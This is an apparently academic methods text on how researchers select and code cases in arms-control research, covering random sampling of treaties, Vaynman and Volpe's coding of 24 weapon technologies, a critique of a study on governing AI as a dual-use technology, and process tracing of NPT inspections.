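When the set of possible cases is small, such as a few dozen weapon technologies, a researcher can code every case. Otherwise the researcher has to choose among them, and random selection seems the obvious protection against bias.

Seawright and Gerring used a simulation to show why random selection works badly for a handful of cases. A computer drew 500 random samples of 1,000 cases and 500 of five cases, using a variable that ranged from 0 to 1 and had an average of 0.5. Random selection was unbiased at both sizes, since the sample averages had a mean of 0.499 for the large samples and 0.508 for the small ones. But the averages of the small samples varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.128 compared with 0.009. Roughly a third of the small samples would therefore have missed the true average by more than 0.128. Someone doing five case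 studies has only one such sample and cannot tell whether its average is far off.

Seawright and Gerring recommend purposive choice, or selecting cases for their position in the whole population of cases. A typical case fits a known pattern closely and is good for checking whether the supposed cause really produced the result. A deviant case breaks the pattern and may reveal a cause that the theory missed. The NPT is a deviant case for the conjecture that states restrict membership when cheating is tempting. Diverse cases cover the range of a cause or an outcome, such as a technology with no agreement, one with an uninspected treaty and one with an inspected treaty. Extreme cases have unusually high or low values of a cause or an outcome and are mainly useful for exploration. An influential case is worth rechecking because a statistical result depends on it. Researchers also pair cases that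 differ mainly in the supposed cause, or choose a hard case in which the theory should fail.

All these labels describe how a case relates to others, so they mean nothing until the researcher has defined the population of cases. Seawright and Gerring acknowledge that scholars often choose cases for practical reasons, such as time, money, expertise and access. They accept this if the scholar later works out how the chosen cases compare with the rest of the population.

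Researchers can also combine deliberate and random choice. In Seawright and Gerring's running example, which relates national wealth to democracy, 26 countries lie close to the general pattern. A researcher who wants a typical case could draw one of these at random to avoid picking the country that best suits the argument.

### A random sample of treaties

Random sampling becomes much more useful when there are many cases and enough people to code them. Koremenos built such a sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the collection in which member states must register their agreements. She listed the agreements under eight subject headings covering economics, the environment, human rights and security, put them in random order and checked each against five rules. She excluded agreements that

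- only prepared other negotiations or named the host of a conference,
- did not include at least two states,
- did not concern behaviour that anyone could observe,
- only carried out another agreement, or
- only extended an earlier agreement in time.

Barbara Koremenos's 2009 results cover 145 agreements. *The COIL sample* (2016), a chapter in her later book on the project, explains that the random draw corrects two generalizations that the wider sample does not support. Scholars who concentrate on the World Trade Organization come to believe that the temptation to cheat is present throughout economic cooperation, and those who concentrate on a few famous human rights treaties come to believe that it is absent from the whole field of human rights.

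It also puts the well-known weapons treaties in context. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, another chapter, just over half of the sampled agreements provide for monitoring. Intergovernmental organisations help monitor 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements but fewer than a quarter of the other security agreements. The IAEA's monitoring role is therefore fairly normal for disarmament but unusual for security agreements in general.

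Comparing many treaties also draws attention to provisions that a treaty lacks, which someone reading that treaty alone might not notice. Koremenos (2011) asked why states left punishment out of the NPT but set it out in great detail in the International Coffee Agreements. She proposed that states sometimes omit important provisions deliberately and rely on informal punishment instead.

However, random sampling cannot supply cases that are not on the list. The United Nations collection contains only concluded agreements, not failed negotiations, and Koremenos notes that her data omit informal cooperation. The eleven voluntary norms on cyber operations would therefore not appear in it. *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets* (2016), an appendix to the same book, argues that critics sometimes exaggerate such problems because they misunderstand which population a study is about.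 This is a good defence for a theory of how states design treaties, but not for a theory of whether states reach agreement, because the sample has no cases in which they failed to.

### Successes that never enter the record

Some successes are missing because they left no event to record. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found this problem in research on sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argued that the poor record of sanctions in halting such programmes leaves out their main effect.

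Since the late 1970s, American legislation has made the threat of sanctions credible, and leaders consider that risk before they start a programme. The threat deters those who depend heavily on the United States for their economy or security, because they have the most to lose. The governments that go ahead are less dependent and can withstand sanctions better, so the United States ends up imposing sanctions on the states least likely to give in.

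Suppose twelve governments would start a nuclear weapons programme if there were no threat of sanctions, and eight of them depend on the United States. If the threat deters all eight, the other four start programmes, suffer sanctions and carry on. A list of imposed sanctions would show four failures in four attempts, although the policy had prevented eight of the twelve programmes.

Miller tested the argument with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, summarises the puzzle of why nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have done so since. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), adds that a credible threat of sanctions can also stop a programme already under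 way, if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were.

Export controls could also explain the decline in new programmes, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their controls on nuclear equipment, also dates from the mid-1970s. But export controls should restrain any state that needs foreign equipment, whereas Miller's theory predicts restraint mainly among states that depend on the United States. His statistics show that dependent states pursued nuclear weapons less after the sanctions policy began. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11 9*, a scholarly discussion of his later book, Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on American sanctions from the mid-1970s convincing. It would still be difficult to separate the two causes completely, because many states that relied on American protection also imported their nuclear equipment.

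A study like this has to choose its cases from all the states that had both a reason to want the bomb and a realistic prospect of building one, whether or not they ever started a weapons program, rather than from a list of sanctions.

### What a wide review of treaties found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews statistical research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations among the 24,096 records they examined. The meta-analysis statistically combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

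*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. It found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In these five areas, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, were the only design choice associated with better results, while complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not.

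The team had planned comparisons by policy area and by enforcement mechanism in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are less likely to have tried many features until one produced a result.

However, the review covers only treaties that someone had evaluated statistically, a small and unusual part of the more than 250,000 in existence. It excludes bilateral agreements, including those between Washington and Moscow. It also excludes historical case studies, which supply much of the evidence on arms control. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties without a measurable effect may not have been studied rigorously enough.

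How the team combined results may also matter. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimate by its uncertainty, so a small effect in a huge data set can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Trade researchers can draw on records for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, while a study of a near-universal security treaty has hardly any non-members to compare with the members.

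States also decide whether to join. In the review, the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increased child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they ignore them. If so, part of the apparent harm could be due to which governments joined. The review gives good reason to doubt that treaties generally work, but it is weak evidence about any particular arms control regime.

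### An audit of a study on AI

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, drew lessons for AI from five arrangements: the IAEA; the START treaties on American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear arsenals; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons; the Biological Weapons Convention; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary 1996 agreement under which states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. They examined each one's purpose, its powers, how its members govern it, and what happened when someone suspected a breach.

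They chose arrangements for dual-use technologies because AI is also dual-use. But they state no rule that would lead another researcher to the same five, or explain why the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for instance, is not among them. All five arrangements were established. They mention two failures only in passing: START II and a protocol, rejected by the United States in 2001, that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention.

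The cases do differ in one important feature, inspections. The nuclear and chemical arrangements include them, while Wassenaar and the Biological Weapons Convention do not. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. Their strongest example is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people.

Wasil and colleagues found suspected or confirmed misconduct under all five arrangements. Iran pursued a secret nuclear programme, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the ban, and Russia stopped inspections under New START. Critics also accuse Russia of undermining Wassenaar by blocking updates to its control lists. Because Wasil and colleagues looked for an example under each arrangement, their cases cannot show whether inspections made breaches rarer.

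The evidence on detection is also mixed. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, but an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, first exposed Iran's in 2002. IAEA inspectors then established that Iran had violated its obligations, and the Security Council later imposed sanctions. This supports the narrower claim in the body of the paper, that verification helps establish whether a state has complied.

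The paper draws five lessons in its summary and adds another, on enforcement, in the body. Only some of these lessons require a comparison with failed negotiations.

| Lesson | Evidence that would test it | Failed negotiations needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification is essential | Regimes that members obeyed and regimes that they broke, with and without inspections | No |
| Governance gives weight to both powerful states and world regions | A wider set of existing institutions | Only if the claim is that this persuades states to join |
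| Agreements balance transparency against privacy | Talks that failed over inspections and talks that succeeded | Yes |
| Agreements must adapt to new technology | Regimes that adapted and regimes that did not, and how each fared | No |
| Shared benefits encourage participation | Proposals with and without benefits, including those that states rejected | Yes |
| Enforcement may depend on other institutions | Breaches that led to penalties and breaches that did not | No |

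The protocol rejected in 2001 is the most relevant case for the lesson on transparency, but Wasil and colleagues explain its rejection in two different ways. In their account of the convention, the United States objected that the proposed measures would not verify compliance effectively. In their lessons, it objected that the measures could expose proprietary information. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the measures provided either too little transparency to reach the floor or so much that they exceeded the ceiling. Both objections may have been sincere, but more intrusive inspections would address the first while making the second worse. To treat the protocol as a full negative case, Wasil and colleagues would have had to find out which objection mattered more.

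The lesson on shared benefits rests on the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation, which both support peaceful uses of the technology they oversee and have well over 170 members each. But the Baruch Plan also promised to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy, and it failed. A researcher who added it to the comparison would have to explain why the same kind of offer was not enough in 1946, though adding it would not prove that benefits are useless.

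## Coding a whole population: 24 weapon technologies

Researchers who study every case in a population can't pick only the ones that suit their theory. Vaynman and Volpe took this approach to arms control, asking whether the overlap between a technology's military and civilian uses affects whether states agree to limit it and how they verify the limits. They listed 24 weapon technologies and split five of them into two periods because the technology had changed. They then wrote a case study of each of the 29 resulting episodes.

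### Studying every case qualitatively

Political scientists call this practice large-N qualitative analysis, where N is the number of cases. The researcher proposes a regularity, such as "states that undergo a social revolution become durable dictatorships", and defines the full set of cases in which it should hold. The researcher then traces the causes within every case and reports how often the proposed cause operated. The method suits rare events, such as revolutions and wars between great powers, because nobody could study thousands of cases this closely.

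Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that great powers tend to stay at peace while their leaders expect trade to continue, and take more risks when they expect to lose it. Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and concluded that economic interdependence had played a moderate to strong part in 30 of them.

A share like this proves little by itself. Erica De Bruin studied whether rulers can protect themselves from coups by creating counterweights, bodies that can check the power of rivals. In her data, 21 of the 29 coup attempts that faced many counterweights failed, but this means little without the failure rate of attempts that faced few. Vaynman and Volpe's set of 24 technologies allows this kind of comparison because it includes both technologies that should be easy to control and ones that should be hard.

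Covering every case limits how much a researcher can write about each one. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe devote 14 pages to space technology but only three to motor vehicles.

### Two properties of a technology

The first property, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

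- Physical properties, such as size. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while some germs with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
- The development process, meaning how far military and civilian versions share equipment and production methods.
- Doctrine and deployment, or where and how armed forces keep and use the technology.
- The speed of conversion from civilian to military use. The longer conversion takes, the more time other states have to notice.

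When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat by passing a weapons plant off as a civilian one. Other states then need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect this.

Integration, the second property, is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It has two attributes. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses, and marginal cost is the cost of developing and deploying each additional unit. Cheap technologies spread more easily, especially if they also help produce other innovations.

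Inspectors can learn more that is unrelated to the agreement when a state uses the technology more widely. Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors might learn how many unarmed military drones those factories could build in wartime, which buildings to bomb, and how a commercial rival makes its batteries. Inspectors at a nuclear power station would learn much less about a state's non-nuclear forces, because states usually keep nuclear plants apart from other activities.

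In terms of Coe and Vaynman's inequality, low distinguishability makes it less likely that national intelligence will reach the floor, and high integration lowers the ceiling. Combining the two properties gives four predictions:

- If a technology is distinguishable and niche (little integrated), it creates few obstacles, and states can choose among many forms of verification.
- If it is indistinguishable and integrated, states need intrusive inspections but cannot afford what these would reveal. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone and expect almost no agreements in it.
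- If it is indistinguishable and niche, states can sometimes agree, usually on narrow limits with intrusive inspections.
- If it is distinguishable and integrated, states can also sometimes agree, but they rely on national intelligence or restrict when, where and how closely inspectors may look.

All four predictions assume that other influences, such as the balance of power, are equal.

### Fixing the universe

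The population consists of every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, defined here as starting around 1760. A weapon is an object used to injure people or damage equipment. A platform, such as a warship, combines weapons with a vehicle or delivery system.

Four kinds of military technology fall outside the universe:

- components, such as a rocket's fuel pump;
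- technologies that enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and stealth;
- support and logistics, such as railways and communications;
- means of production, such as industrial manufacturing.

The coding excludes some general technologies but includes weapons based on them. It leaves out information technology as a whole but counts tools for breaking into or disrupting computers as cyber weapons. It leaves out railways but includes railway guns up to 1945, when they became obsolete.

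No accepted list of weapon technologies existed, so Vaynman and Volpe applied their rules to several lists made for other purposes. They started with a list of revolutions in military affairs, but it lacked some well-known weapons. Economists' data on the spread of technology mostly covered civilian goods, and the American government's lists of critical technologies included almost every modern innovation. Vaynman and Volpe then read the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure their own list included everything states had limited.

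They had to find the failures in histories of negotiations, which are less complete than a collection of treaties because historians may never have written about a proposal that one government quickly dropped. A coder could therefore record that nobody tried to control a weapon when somebody did. The gap shouldn't remove the technology from the universe, since any weapon qualifies whether or not it was the subject of talks. A separate list could help to find the missing proposals. The think tank CNAS (2022), for example, published a table of historical attempts at arms control as an appendix to a study of military AI.

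### The codebook

The codebook takes a coder through four steps for each technology:

1. Define the technology and its boundaries, and identify its military and civilian forms.
2. Write a timeline, including when the technology entered use, whether it began as a civilian or military invention, and when it changed significantly.
3. For each period, score distinguishability as high or low, and do the same for military and civilian integration separately.
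4. Record any attempt to limit the technology, including ideas that governments rejected before negotiations began, and any fears about what inspectors might learn.

The coder decides which attributes matter most for each technology, since no formula combines them into a score. Air defence systems, for example, are expensive, which suggests low integration, but armed forces deploy them alongside almost every other kind of unit. Vaynman and Volpe gave more weight to this wide deployment than to the expense and scored military integration as high. Another coder might reasonably disagree in a closer case.

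### The results

Most of the 29 episodes ended in some agreement, and most of the failures were in the dead zone.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Agreement | No agreement | Imposed on a defeated state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Indistinguishable and integrated (dead zone) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Indistinguishable and niche | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Distinguishable and integrated | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
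| Total | 29 | 19 | 7 | 3 |

Long-range rockets since 1970 and space technology before 1970 are the two episodes that are both distinguishable and niche. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Biotechnology is the exception in that group because of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Among the indistinguishable and niche technologies, states reached agreements on nuclear technology, chemical weapons and early biological weapons, but not on rockets before 1970, firearms before 1840 or hypersonic vehicles.

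The largest group consists mainly of conventional arms, such as warships, aircraft, artillery and armoured vehicles. Of its 13 negotiated episodes, six relied on national intelligence alone and seven combined it with limited inspections. The Korean armistice of 1953, for instance, allowed inspectors to count arriving weapons only at designated ports of entry.

The three imposed episodes concern airships, railway guns and torpedoes. After the First World War, Allied inspectors made repeated surprise visits to German factories, many of which could produce both civilian and military goods. Germany had lost the war and could not refuse, so these episodes are weak evidence of what states accept voluntarily.

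### Long-range rockets, 1964 and after

A technology can move from one group to another, which allows a comparison over time. In the early 1960s, space rockets were often modified nuclear missiles. The Soviet R-7 missile had carried the first Sputnik into orbit in 1957, and American Atlas missiles lifted the Mercury capsules. In a 1962 estimate, US intelligence identified the main Soviet space facilities but noted that the space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites.

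In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. A state could easily have evaded the missile freeze by stockpiling space rockets and converting them later. The plan therefore required both sides to declare the plants that made space rockets, announce every launch, let inspectors see each rocket beforehand, and explain what each one was for. The Soviet Union rejected inspections, and the talks failed.

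The two kinds of rocket then became less alike. Space rockets grew larger, still mostly used liquid fuel, and spent days being prepared on open launch pads. Missiles went into hardened silos, and later onto mobile launchers, and many used solid fuel so that crews could fire them at short notice. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s relied on each country's own intelligence.

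Coe and Vaynman had credited this success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets also changed, and note that the stated reason for confidence in the 1971 estimate was the differences between Soviet boosters and launch sites, not better cameras. This is good evidence that distinguishability mattered, but observers still had to see the silos, and according to the appendix, satellites made the differences increasingly visible. The two changes came so close together that this case can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

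The failure of 1964 had other possible causes. According to the appendix, Moscow expected to catch up in missiles soon and didn't want a freeze that would keep it behind. American officials worried that inspections might expose the design of their warheads, and may not have carried out their own proposal. The worry about warheads fits the theory poorly, because inspections of a niche technology should have been fairly safe.

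The theory also predicts that if space rockets and missiles become hard to tell apart again, states will find it harder to limit long-range missiles without inspecting civilian launch sites. Iran and China have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and in 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuel rocket for launching satellites.

### Anti-satellite weapons

Space technology changed in the opposite direction. Early satellites each did one job, which an observer could often infer from the orbit and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit but contained no means of verification, because American officials believed their own intelligence would detect a serious violation. They also thought neither side had much reason to cheat, since missiles delivered warheads more cheaply and effectively.

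From the 1970s, spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock with one another, so a craft able to approach a satellite and repair it could also destroy it. Satellites were also becoming part of ordinary warfare, helping armies to navigate and aim, and businesses used them for communications and surveying. Vaynman and Volpe therefore code space technology as changing from distinguishable and niche to indistinguishable and integrated.

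The superpowers first discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979. The Carter administration wanted one, but its officials privately recognised that verification would be extremely difficult because so many other spacecraft could serve as weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered purely civilian. The Americans refused but could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. They also suspected the Soviet Union of hiding weapons on its satellites.

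The article counts a second failed negotiation in 1981 and 1982, but the appendix describes the early 1980s as a series of Soviet proposals, including draft treaties at the United Nations, that the United States rejected. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify. It added that letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft could reveal sensitive information and harm civilian uses of space. The last round, from 1987 to 1989, failed because American officials stressed the need for inspections but would not accept the risks to their own satellites.

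Something about the weapons must have made a difference in the failure of the first anti-satellite talks, which is usually attributed to the collapse of relations between the superpowers. The timing counts against that explanation. The talks had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same governments had signed SALT II, which limited strategic missiles. They also agreed on detailed inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987, while the last anti-satellite talks were going on. Poor relations would have affected negotiations over both kinds of weapons.

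That difference may not have been verification. The United States was developing its own anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985, and a government that wants to keep a weapon has a motive to call a ban unverifiable. The report to Congress is therefore weaker evidence than the private doubts of officials in 1978, who were trying to get a ban. A stronger test for the 1980s would be to look for private discussions of whether the United States would want a ban it could verify.

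### Could the pattern be chance?

Dealing the outcomes like cards gives an estimate of how easily the pattern could arise by chance. Without the three imposed episodes, there are 26 cards, one per episode, and seven are marked "no agreement". Dealing five at random to the dead zone can produce 65,780 different hands, of which 665 contain exactly four failures and 21 contain five. The chance of at least four failures is therefore 686 in 65,780, or about 1 per cent.

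The same method can test each property separately. All seven failures are among the 11 indistinguishable episodes and none are among the 15 distinguishable ones, a pattern that would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times. Within the 11, four of the five integrated technologies lacked an agreement, compared with three of the six niche ones. A difference at least that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 35 per cent of the time. The counts therefore support the claim about distinguishability much more strongly than the claim about integration. The evidence for integration comes mainly from the type of verification that states chose and from documents such as those on anti-satellite weapons.

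The episodes aren't independent, although these calculations treat them as if they were. Five technologies appear twice, and treaties from the first period, such as the Outer Space Treaty, could remain in force in the second. A single negotiation can also produce agreement on several technologies. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited fixed-wing aircraft, helicopters, artillery and armoured vehicles, which are four separate episodes in the data. The 26 episodes therefore contain less information than 26 independent ones would.

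### Who codes the cause and who codes the outcome

A coder who knows how negotiations ended may unintentionally score the technology to match. The codebook increases this risk by having coders record whether people at the time worried about telling military and civilian uses apart, since such worries often appear in the negotiating record. Vaynman and Volpe cite the 1984 report to Congress both as evidence that spacecraft were indistinguishable and as evidence of why the talks failed, so the two findings are not independent. It would be better for one team to score the technologies from engineering sources, without reading about the negotiations, and for another to score the outcomes.

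The boundaries between periods need the same protection. The appendix discusses the 1972 missile defence treaty, which also banned space-based systems, among the outcomes for space technology before 1970. If the treaty counted as a limit on space technology in the period when states signed it, the dead zone would contain a second agreement. A possible reply is that the treaty was mainly about missile defence, which the paper codes under air defence.

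The definition of an agreement is also loose. The recorded outcomes for warships include even the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement, but cyber weapons appear in the data as a case without an agreement, although Wassenaar's members have controlled exports of some software for breaking into computers since 2013.

Chemical weapons and modern biotechnology have the same scores, low on distinguishability and military integration and high on civilian integration. The authors still put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical weapons outside it, after examining whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each negotiation. They therefore used part of the outcome to decide which prediction applied.

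The table shows how the 1 per cent figure changes under other choices. Each row makes one change to the original data.

| Change | Chance of a pattern at least this strong |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| One dead-zone failure becomes an agreement | 6.2% |
| Chemical weapons move into the dead zone | 2.8% |
| The four types of weapon in the 1990 treaty count as one episode | 1.7% |
| Only the first episode of each technology counts | 4.8% |
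| Only the latest episode of each technology counts | 0.4% |

The pattern remains under all of these changes, but because the group is so small, changing one disputed score can make the pattern six times as likely to be due to chance.

### What counts as support

Vaynman and Volpe also judged how well each episode supports their theory. They found strong support in 23 episodes and moderate support in one, and scored five as neutral and none as evidence against it. Some of this success comes from predictions that are hard to contradict. For indistinguishable but niche technologies, they expect a serious obstacle that states can sometimes overcome, so both the nuclear episode, in which states overcame it, and the failed missile freeze count as support.

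The Biological Weapons Convention is the only episode with moderate support for the theory. Dual-use problems should doom agreements in the dead zone, yet nearly every state has joined this one. The paper responds that the convention has no verification and that the Soviet Union violated it undetected. It adds that the United States accepted the convention partly because it saw little military value in biological weapons, and so little reason for anyone to cheat. Low military value may explain the case well, but it is a cause outside the theory. The convention contradicts the theory if the prediction is that states will sign no agreement at all, and supports it if the prediction is that they will sign none they can verify. For the case to count as support, the narrower prediction had to be stated before the case was coded.

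The neutral scores are inconsistent too. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles are scored neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive, and the three imposed episodes because the victors' power could explain the outcome. Both decisions are cautious, since the authors could have counted some of these episodes as successes. But motor vehicles are scored as strong support for the dead zone, although the appendix records no attempt to limit them. Armies and rebels mount guns on pickup trucks, but two states seem to have little to gain by banning the trucks. By the standard applied to hypersonic vehicles, this case should be neutral. With motor vehicles, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles all removed, the probability of the dead-zone pattern arising by chance is about 0.9 per cent, so the main result does not depend on the error.

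### Semiconductors and computers

The exclusion rules leave out semiconductors, as a component, and high-performance computers, as a means of production, mainly because the authors study efforts to control armaments. They add that including such technologies would bias the results in their own favour. The appendix gives a quick coding of 12 excluded technologies and rates ten of them, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, as indistinguishable and highly integrated. The authors know of no agreement to limit any of the 12, so if all were added, the dead zone would have 15 episodes, 14 of them failures. The chance of such a pattern would fall to about 1 in 69,000.

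That figure would be misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting vacuum pumps or the telegraph. Mahoney and Goertz's possibility principle would also exclude these two cases, since an agreement nobody had reason to want was hardly possible. The other two excluded technologies, stealth and communications, are distinguishable and integrated, so the rule also removed two failures where the theory predicts that agreements are feasible.

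The claim that states never seriously considered limits is less convincing for computers and semiconductors, because Wassenaar's control lists include both. If its rules on ships count as an outcome, its rules on these two technologies should count as well, and both would then be cases of agreement in the dead zone. These would still be export agreements, which don't require a state to limit or reveal its own stock.

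Excluding enabling technologies makes the test of weapons fairer, but it leaves the data with no evidence about controlling the inputs from which many weapons are made. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, so their pessimistic forecast for it goes beyond the cases on which they tested the theory.

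## Tracing causes within one case: nuclear non-proliferation

States agreed to international inspections of nuclear technology. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because they code the technology as hard to distinguish but little integrated. The fit does not show that these properties caused the agreement. West Germany, Japan and Sweden may have let inspectors into their reactors for reasons unrelated to how isolated the reactors were. Researchers can investigate this through process tracing, which means looking within a single case for the evidence that each step of a causal explanation should have left.

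### Four kinds of evidence

Van Evera's distinction between certain and unique predictions yields four kinds of evidence, which later methodologists restated in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A finding is necessary if the theory cannot be true without it, and sufficient if it would be very unlikely if the theory were false.

Take the claim that West Germany accepted inspections because the United States threatened to withdraw its military protection.

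- A hoop test looks for something necessary but not sufficient. American officials must have discussed the treaty with Bonn before West Germany signed. If they did not, the claim is false. If they did, the claim gains little, because allies discuss most treaties.
- A smoking gun is sufficient but not necessary, such as a cabinet minute in which the chancellor says that West Germany must sign or lose the American troops. Its absence does little harm to the claim, since he could have said this without anyone writing it down.
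- Doubly decisive evidence is both necessary and sufficient. A complete transcript of the meeting that settled the matter could provide it, if the threat had to come up there and nowhere else. Such evidence is rare.
- A straw in the wind is neither. A newspaper editorial complaining about American bullying is slightly more likely if the claim is true.

The table gives each kind of evidence invented probabilities and shows how far it would move a researcher who began with even odds.

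| Test | Chance of the finding if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after a thorough search without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Straw in the wind | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |

### Why did states accept inspections?

Article III of the NPT requires the parties without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (a system of accounts, instruments and inspections) on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such duty. There are four main explanations for why the others accepted this unequal arrangement.

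| Explanation | What the record must contain | What would come close to proving it |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers colluded | Washington and Moscow settled terms between themselves and pressed others to accept | A government that privately wanted to refuse and gave in to a specific threat |
| Non-nuclear states won concessions | They demanded changes, and the drafts then changed | Instructions to accept inspections only in return for a particular concession |
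| The technology was isolated enough to inspect safely | Governments considered what inspectors would see and found it tolerable | A government that refused wide access and accepted narrower access for that reason |
| A norm against the bomb was growing | Officials treated acquiring the bomb as illegitimate before they signed | A threatened and capable state that privately gave up the bomb on moral or reputational grounds |

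Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that both superpowers had found allies with nuclear weapons harder to manage. France was defying the United States within NATO, and China had fallen out with the Soviet Union. The superpowers therefore worked together to stop more states from getting the bomb. They lacked the resources to coerce every state, so the arrangement depended on most states complying willingly. Those states did so because they also preferred a world with few nuclear powers.

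There is good evidence that the superpowers made a deal. President Johnson wanted a treaty, but the United States was also planning a nuclear-armed NATO force that would include West Germany. The Soviet Union opposed anything that brought West Germany closer to the bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts how, between 1964 and 1966, the two governments reached a bilateral agreement on NATO nuclear sharing and the treaty.

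Their reasons are less certain. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was the main cause. He argues that Soviet leaders worried chiefly about Germany, and that the United States changed course because the Soviet Union could now strike American territory, which made sharing nuclear weapons with allies too dangerous. The dates give Nuti some support. According to CNA, Johnson sought a treaty from the time he took office in November 1963, eleven months before China's first nuclear test. But France had tested a bomb in 1960, and Johnson could have wanted a treaty without being willing to give up a NATO force to get one. To decide between the two accounts, a researcher would need to know what reason American officials gave when they dropped the force.

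The evidence for collusion is weaker on inspections. In August 1967 the superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank. Several West European countries already had inspections under Euratom, their joint nuclear organisation, and did not want the IAEA to take over. Moscow did not want American allies to inspect themselves. The final article lets states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which gave Euratom a role. If the superpowers had imposed inspections, they would not have needed this compromise.

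The concessions explanation passes its hoop test because the drafts changed. In 1965 the United Nations General Assembly asked for a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The August 1967 draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. After Mexico and others pressed for more, the next draft, in January 1968, included an article committing the parties to negotiate on disarmament. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, lists this pledge among the terms of the bargain, along with an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Into the bargain*, a doctoral dissertation on the negotiations, disputes explanations based on superpower dominance or on better relations between Washington and Moscow.

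But the changes don't show that states accepted inspections in return for them. The disarmament promise had no deadline and required little of the nuclear powers. The evidence doesn't include an instruction linking the two, such as a foreign ministry telling its delegation not to accept inspections until the disarmament article was in the text.

The order of events also gives the norm explanation some support. Ireland began its campaign for a United Nations resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted one unanimously in 1961. However, Sweden and Switzerland were still studying bombs of their own in the mid-1960s, so the norm had not yet stopped capable states from considering the weapon. A strong norm would also make strict inspections less necessary. The norm may therefore explain later decisions to join the treaty better than it explains Article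 III.

### The West German objection of 1967

In 1967 West German officials worried that IAEA inspectors could pass industrial secrets to foreign competitors. West Germany was building a reactor industry and hoped to export. Its American and British rivals would not have to admit inspectors, because they were firms in nuclear-weapon states.

Negotiators took several steps to meet this objection. The treaty's preamble supports the use of instruments at "certain strategic points" to follow the flow of nuclear material, so that inspectors would not have to roam through a whole plant. In December 1967 Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, which reduced the commercial disadvantage. The IAEA's model agreement for NPT members later required the agency to protect commercial secrets. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975.

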